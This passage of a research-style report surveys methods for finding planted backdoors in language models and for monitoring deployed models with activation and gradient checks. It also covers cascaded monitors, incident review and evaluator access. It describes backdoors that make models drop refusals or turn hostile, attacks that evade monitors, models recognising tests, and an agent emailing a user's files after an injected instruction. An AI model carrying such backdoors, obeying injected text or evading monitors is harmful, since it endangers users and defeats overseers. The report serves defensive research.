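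BAIT searches for the attacker's target text rather than the trigger, and doesn't need gradients. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to a range of harmless prompts. After most first words, the continuation depends on the prompt. But a model trained to output one fixed sentence has learned strong links between the sentence's successive words. Given the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence whatever the prompt, even without the trigger.

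*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's results on 153 models with six types of attack. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which BAIT flagged any model that scored above 0.9. Some of the targets in these tests were fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words, and BAIT depends on the target being a fixed sequence. It could miss a backdoor that makes a model hostile in tone, or willing to answer any harmful request, because such a backdoor need not produce the same words each time.

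### Ordinary words with large effects

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to searching for the trigger, but only in language models that act as classifiers with one-token answers. They fine-tuned a small model to judge film reviews and taught it to call any review followed by "Tell me seriously." positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each one pushed the model towards calling negative reviews positive. "Seriously", from the trigger phrase, ranked 830th, behind "effective" in first place.

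The clean version of the model had the same problem. Words such as "loves" and "masterpiece" had strong effects, as expected in a model that judges sentiment. The strongest three-word phrase moved the average margin between the two answers to −0.997, where −1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer. The strongest phrase in the poisoned model reached −0.999. A short phrase that changes nearly every answer is therefore not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

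To separate the two, Li and colleagues use activations. A word like "Effective" moves a negative review's activation towards those of real positive reviews, whereas an arbitrary trigger changes the answer by another route. Their method adds a penalty for the first kind of movement:

total = margin + 50 × similarity to the normal direction

Lower totals are more suspicious. "Effective" gets 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" gets 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. This moves "Effective" from 1st place to 2,354th and "seriously" from 830th to 2nd.

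The table shows results for 50 Qwen3-4B models that sort questions into seven topics, 40 of them poisoned and 10 clean. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class. DBS and PICCOLO are earlier gradient-based methods.

| Method | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, testing real tokens | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, gradient search over embeddings | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
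| DBS | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Testing real tokens without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

Testing real tokens also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in the models poisoned with "Tell me seriously", while the same search without the penalty recovered 13. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because there were only 10 clean models. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, testing real tokens took about 23 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the gradient search.

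The penalty also causes the search to miss some backdoors. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", whose words themselves suggest a positive review, both versions missed all ten poisoned models. These backdoors were less well hidden in other ways, though. Other words of praise also triggered them, with a median success rate of 42%, and a filter for out-of-place words caught the trigger.

### Searching with only a suspected behaviour

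In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a much wider range of language models. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled harmful prompts as safe, and others became negative, either in overall tone or about a particular person. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

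Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave in general, just as the search in the small network reached 4 with a different input. SODA recovered six planted triggers exactly from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but Skapars and colleagues gave it the logits from the triggered outputs, which an auditor would have only after a well-recorded incident.

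Hughes and colleagues had more success with a simple look-up. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. They describe this as recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but they made the test easier by including the trigger in the list and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. The look-up takes about 3.6 million prompts per model, and testing every pair of tokens from the same list would multiply this by 24,000.

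A first-place ranking could also be meaningless. In one Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In a Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time, compared with 97% for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a successful token shows that a behaviour can be elicited, not that anyone planted a trigger for it.

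The paper proposes a second-derivative test to distinguish planted triggers from ordinary jailbreak strings. When the model refuses a request, the strength of its refusal depends on certain weights, and changing the input changes that dependence. Planted triggers reduced this effect more than ordinary jailbreak strings did, apparently because the triggers bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only tokens that cut the effect to 80% or less removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper defines the test with a 70% cutoff, so the filter still needs to be tested on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

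Another approach is to sample text from the suspect model in the hope that it will reproduce memorised triggers from its poisoned training data, as the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 short samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. This was one model with an unusually diffuse trigger, so the approach may work better on fixed phrases.

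A search may correctly detect a backdoor without identifying the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful replies. An operator who blocks only the recovered phrase may therefore leave the backdoor usable. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that catches a backdoor as it acts, so the operator doesn't need to know the phrase.

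## Running backward checks on a deployed model

The compute needed for a backward pass hardly matters in an experiment on a few hundred prompts. A service that handles millions of requests would need that compute for every request, and would also have to deal with false alarms. Both problems limit how an operator can use gradients on live traffic. An investigator studying one incident has more time but needs more access.

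### The cost of a backward pass

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying activations by weight matrices. In the small network, four weights connect the two inputs to the two hidden units, so the forward pass takes four multiplications at that layer. The backward pass takes another four to carry the gradient from the hidden units back to the inputs. The gradients for the weights take four more, because each is one input times one backpropagated number.

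The same count applies to larger matrices. A backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes if it computes every gradient, and about as much as one forward pass if it computes only input and activation gradients. The second figure is higher on long prompts because attention heads compare tokens by multiplying activations by other activations, and the backward pass needs gradients for both.

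A check like GradSafe, which compares weight gradients, takes the compute of about three forward passes, including the initial one. Attribution to words or SAE latents takes about two. Grad Detect can use only the last five layers. In a 32-layer model, the backward pass through those layers takes the compute of at most about 2 × 5/32, or 0.3, forward passes.

A monitor could save one forward pass by reusing the one that produced the reply, but only if the server kept the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Serving software normally discards them once the next layer has used them. In Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, the backward pass needs roughly 17 × 4,096 numbers per token from each layer. At two bytes each, that is 4.5 MB per token across all 32 layers, or 4.5 GB for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The server ordinarily keeps only the keys and values that later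 tokens attend to, which take about 0.13 MB per token.

An operator can reduce memory use by storing only the residual stream at the start of each layer, about 0.26 MB per token, and recalculating the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass, so a full check takes about as much compute as four forward passes instead of three.

Weight gradients also take up memory. At two bytes per weight, a full gradient for a model with 8 billion weights occupies 16 GB, as much as the model itself. Training software sums the gradients of many examples, but a monitor needs a separate gradient for each request.

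This may explain why GradSafe used more extra GPU memory than Llama Guard or WildGuard in the guardrail comparison by Wang and colleagues, even though each of those loads a separate language model. Gradient Cuff needed almost no extra memory but caused one of the longest delays, because it estimates its gradient from repeated forward passes. Most of the other guardrails added no more than about half a second.

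### Monitors that use only activations

An operator could have a second model read only the deployed model's answers and written reasoning. However, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, which is a reason to use signals from inside the model as well. Of these signals, activations take the least compute to obtain.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor of this kind, known as LCF. It looks for unusual jumps between layers at the last token of the prompt:

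1. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's.
2. For each entry of this difference, subtract the average for 200 clean prompts and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Take the length of the resulting vector as the layer's score.
4. Combine the scores of all the layers, allowing for the fact that some normally rise and fall together, and flag the prompt if the total is too high.

Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is 0.5 away from its average, while another has a standard deviation of 2 and is 2 away. Dividing each distance by its standard deviation gives 5 and 1, so the layer's score is √(25 + 1) ≈ 5.1. The smaller change contributes more because that entry normally varies less.

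Min, Pham and Sun tested 14 planted backdoors on each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The monitor missed an average of 0.7% to 9.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. The averages in the paper's abstract are lower because they leave out one backdoor on Qwen2.5-14B, for which the monitor missed 77.5% of triggered prompts. The paper excludes this case, and a similar one on Llama-3, because the models also produced the backdoor's output on clean prompts. On two of the models, running the monitor changed throughput by no more than 0.1%.

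LCF also flagged between 12% and 16% of clean prompts, although its threshold was supposed to flag 10%. On a million harmless requests, that rate would produce at least 120,000 false alarms. The clean examples used for calibration must come from the same kind of task as the deployed model's traffic, because calibration on general instructions did not transfer to email or questions about code.

The paper compares LCF with LLMScan, which skips layers and replaces tokens one at a time to measure their effects. LLMScan had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every test, whereas LCF scored as low as 0.647 on harmful requests without jailbreak wording. But LLMScan trains on labelled examples of each attack. It also needs 65 to 113 forward passes per prompt, and on one model it took 4.7 seconds per prompt on an A100.

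| Check | Approximate cost per request, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| LCF | Under 0.001 beyond the model's normal forward pass |
| Attribution to words or latents | 2 |
| Weight gradients | 3 |
| Weight gradients with recalculated activations | 4 |
| LLMScan | 65–113 |

A gradient check therefore falls between the two, but it still takes too much computation to run on every request without a strong reason.

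### Two checks in sequence

The two-stage arrangement that Keenan and colleagues suggest could use a gradient check as its second stage, after an activation check on all traffic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. If the activation check detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If the gradient check then flags 90% of those harmful requests and 1% of those harmless ones, 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones remain.

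| Design | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alerts that are correct | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation check alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Gradient check alone, equally accurate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 300% |
| Activation check, then gradient check | 81 | 100 | 45% | 3% |

The last column gives computation relative to one forward pass over every request. The first check flags 10,089 requests, about 1% of the total. Rerunning the forward pass and computing weight gradients takes as much computation as three forward passes for each flagged request, so total computation rises by about 3%. With both checks, the operator misses nine more harmful requests than with one, but reviewers examine 181 alerts instead of 10,089.

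These results depend on how rare harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same two checks would leave 8,100 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, so 99% of the alerts would be correct. An operator who tests a monitor on data with many attacks will therefore overestimate how useful its alerts will be in deployment.

The saving depends on how much traffic the first check sends to the second. If LCF's false-alarm rate of 12% to 16% applied here, the second stage would add about 36% to 48%, not 3%.

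Developers already use cascades of this kind with other checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one with two language models as classifiers, where the first screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the second, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first model uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, so the cascade uses on average 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on everything. The first model accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so replacing it with a probe on existing activations would remove most of that compute.

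*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs across many of its products. It adds that other probes are also in production, and placing them in front of larger classifiers has cut costs by more than a factor of ten. All these checks need only forward passes. A gradient check could replace the larger classifier, but it would have to do better than a language model that reads the conversation.

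### When both checks make the same mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the gradient check is as accurate on flagged requests as on ordinary ones. But the harmless requests that reach it have already triggered one false alarm, and they may be unusually likely to trigger another. If the gradient check flagged 30% of them instead of 1%, about 3,000 false alarms would remain, and only 2.6% of the alerts would be correct. If it flagged all of them, the second stage would remove no false alarms.

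Shared errors on harmful requests do less damage. If the gradient check missed only requests that the first check had also missed, it would flag all 90 harmful requests it received, instead of 81. The ten that the first check missed would still get through.

Different checks on a model are likely to share errors. A final-layer weight gradient contains the activation as a factor, so an activation probe and a gradient check use some of the same information. Training data can also give two different checks the same fault. Kale and Vishwanath found that seven numbers describing a conversation's position and text lengths were enough to distinguish injected from ordinary moments with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model. Probes trained on the usual data relied partly on such cues. At the default threshold, they flagged a median of 80% of matching moments in conversations with no injection,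 and 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

Adding these harmless cases to the training data cut the two rates to 17% and 11%. False alarms also fell in applications absent from the training data, but there the new probes flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the old ones. If an operator trained both stages on the original data, the second stage would probably confirm many of the first stage's false alarms.

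An operator can find out by measuring the second check's false-alarm rate on harmless requests that the first has flagged, not on a random sample of traffic. Combining checks that use different evidence also helps. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk in perception systems, and recommend combining monitors of inputs, internals and outputs.

Attackers can also train models or craft inputs to mislead gradient and activation checks, and one attack may defeat both stages. When Min, Pham and Sun tested LCF against an attacker who knew how it worked, up to 76.5% of triggered prompts got past it for one of three backdoors, but no more than 16.5% for the other two.

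### Reviewing an incident

An alert that survives both checks still needs an explanation. For the agent that emailed a user's files to a stranger, an investigator could proceed in this order:

1. Preserve the context. The operator saves the complete prompt, including the system prompt and tool results, along with the model's exact weights, the sampling settings and any activations that the monitor stored. A later version of the model may have different gradients on the same text. Only the operator can do this, unless it has agreed to share its logs.
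2. Form a hypothesis. The transcript may be enough to suggest that a sentence in the web page caused the email. A lens or a verbaliser may suggest something that the transcript doesn't show, as in Anthropic's audits, but this requires activations. The investigator should write down which result would count against the hypothesis before computing any scores, because an attribution method always ranks something first.
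3. Attribute the action to words and internal features. The investigator runs a backward pass from the contrast between the email tool and the expected action. This needs the weights, or remote access that allows gradient calculations.
4. Test the leading candidates. Deleting a sentence and rerunning the agent requires only control over the full prompt. Ablating a latent, or steering with it to see whether the behaviour returns, requires the ability to change activations during the forward pass.
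5. Search for other cases. A text search can find the same sentence elsewhere, and a dot product with a suspicious direction can find related cases among stored activations. This step requires access to other users' traffic, which raises privacy problems that the first four may not.

The fourth step needs repeated runs, because a model that samples its output may act differently each time. Suppose the agent sends the email in 18 of 20 runs with the suspect sentence and in 1 of 20 without it. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length instead should leave the rate near 18 of 20. If the agent also stops sending the email after that deletion, the action was easily disrupted, and the experiment provides little evidence about the suspect sentence.

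A model's internals may not reveal why it learned to follow such instructions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Investigators could use attribution scores to decide which training data or environments to ask about, but they would still need access to them.

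### Working through an interface alone

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can't compute a gradient, but can still estimate how much each token affects the reply. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which replaces a token with a similar one and checks whether the replies change by more than they normally vary.

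For each token, the auditor uses a separate embedding model to choose a few close neighbours as replacements. The auditor then samples many replies to the original prompt and to each altered version, and converts the replies to vectors that represent their meaning. Each altered version's set of vectors is compared with the original's using the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two sets minus the average distance within each set.

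Suppose two replies to the original prompt are 0.20 apart on average, and so are two replies to an altered prompt. If a reply to one prompt and a reply to the other are 0.21 apart on average, the energy distance is 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02, so the change had little effect. If that average is 0.45 instead, the energy distance is 0.50. Comparing a single reply to each prompt could not reliably distinguish these cases, because replies to the same prompt also differ.

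Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method with requests for legal advice. In one example, the replies depend mainly on the alleged crime, but in another they depend on the person's name, which should be irrelevant. An auditor who found that the replies depended on the name would have evidence of a problem without knowing anything about the model's internals.

With a prompt of 200 tokens, three neighbours per token and 20 replies for each version, the auditor needs 12,000 replies, plus 20 for the original prompt, whereas a gradient method would need one backward pass. A significance test at the 5% level would flag about ten of the 200 tokens by chance even if none mattered, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold or a second set of replies.

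Like leave-one-out, the method can miss an instruction that appears twice. An outsider also can't alter a hidden system prompt, and may not know that it exists. The paper gives examples but doesn't benchmark the method against others, so it is hard to say how often it highlights the right tokens.

In the incident review, an outsider with this kind of access could form a hypothesis and test it by changing the visible text, but could not recover the original context, trace internal features or search for other victims.

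### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators much deeper access, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, warns that these evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

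An earlier post, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because serious problems can arise while a company uses the model internally before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Still, earlier versions of a model would be valuable for the methods described here, because investigators could compare activations and weights before and after the training that may have caused a problem.

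Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

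*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Even employee-like access may not be enough for a gradient check. Many employees of an AI company don't need to run code on the weights of its most capable models, so an evaluator with the same permissions might be able to read documents and interview staff but not run a backward pass. The whole incident review would require an explicit right to compute gradients, change activations and search logs.

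The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

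Evaluators may also face limits on what they can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

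Reuters reports that the information evaluators need to judge a risk can overlap with what companies regard as important intellectual property. This matters especially for evidence from a model's internals, because an attribution result may depend on activations, weights or training details that the company won't release. Outside experts could not then repeat the calculation.
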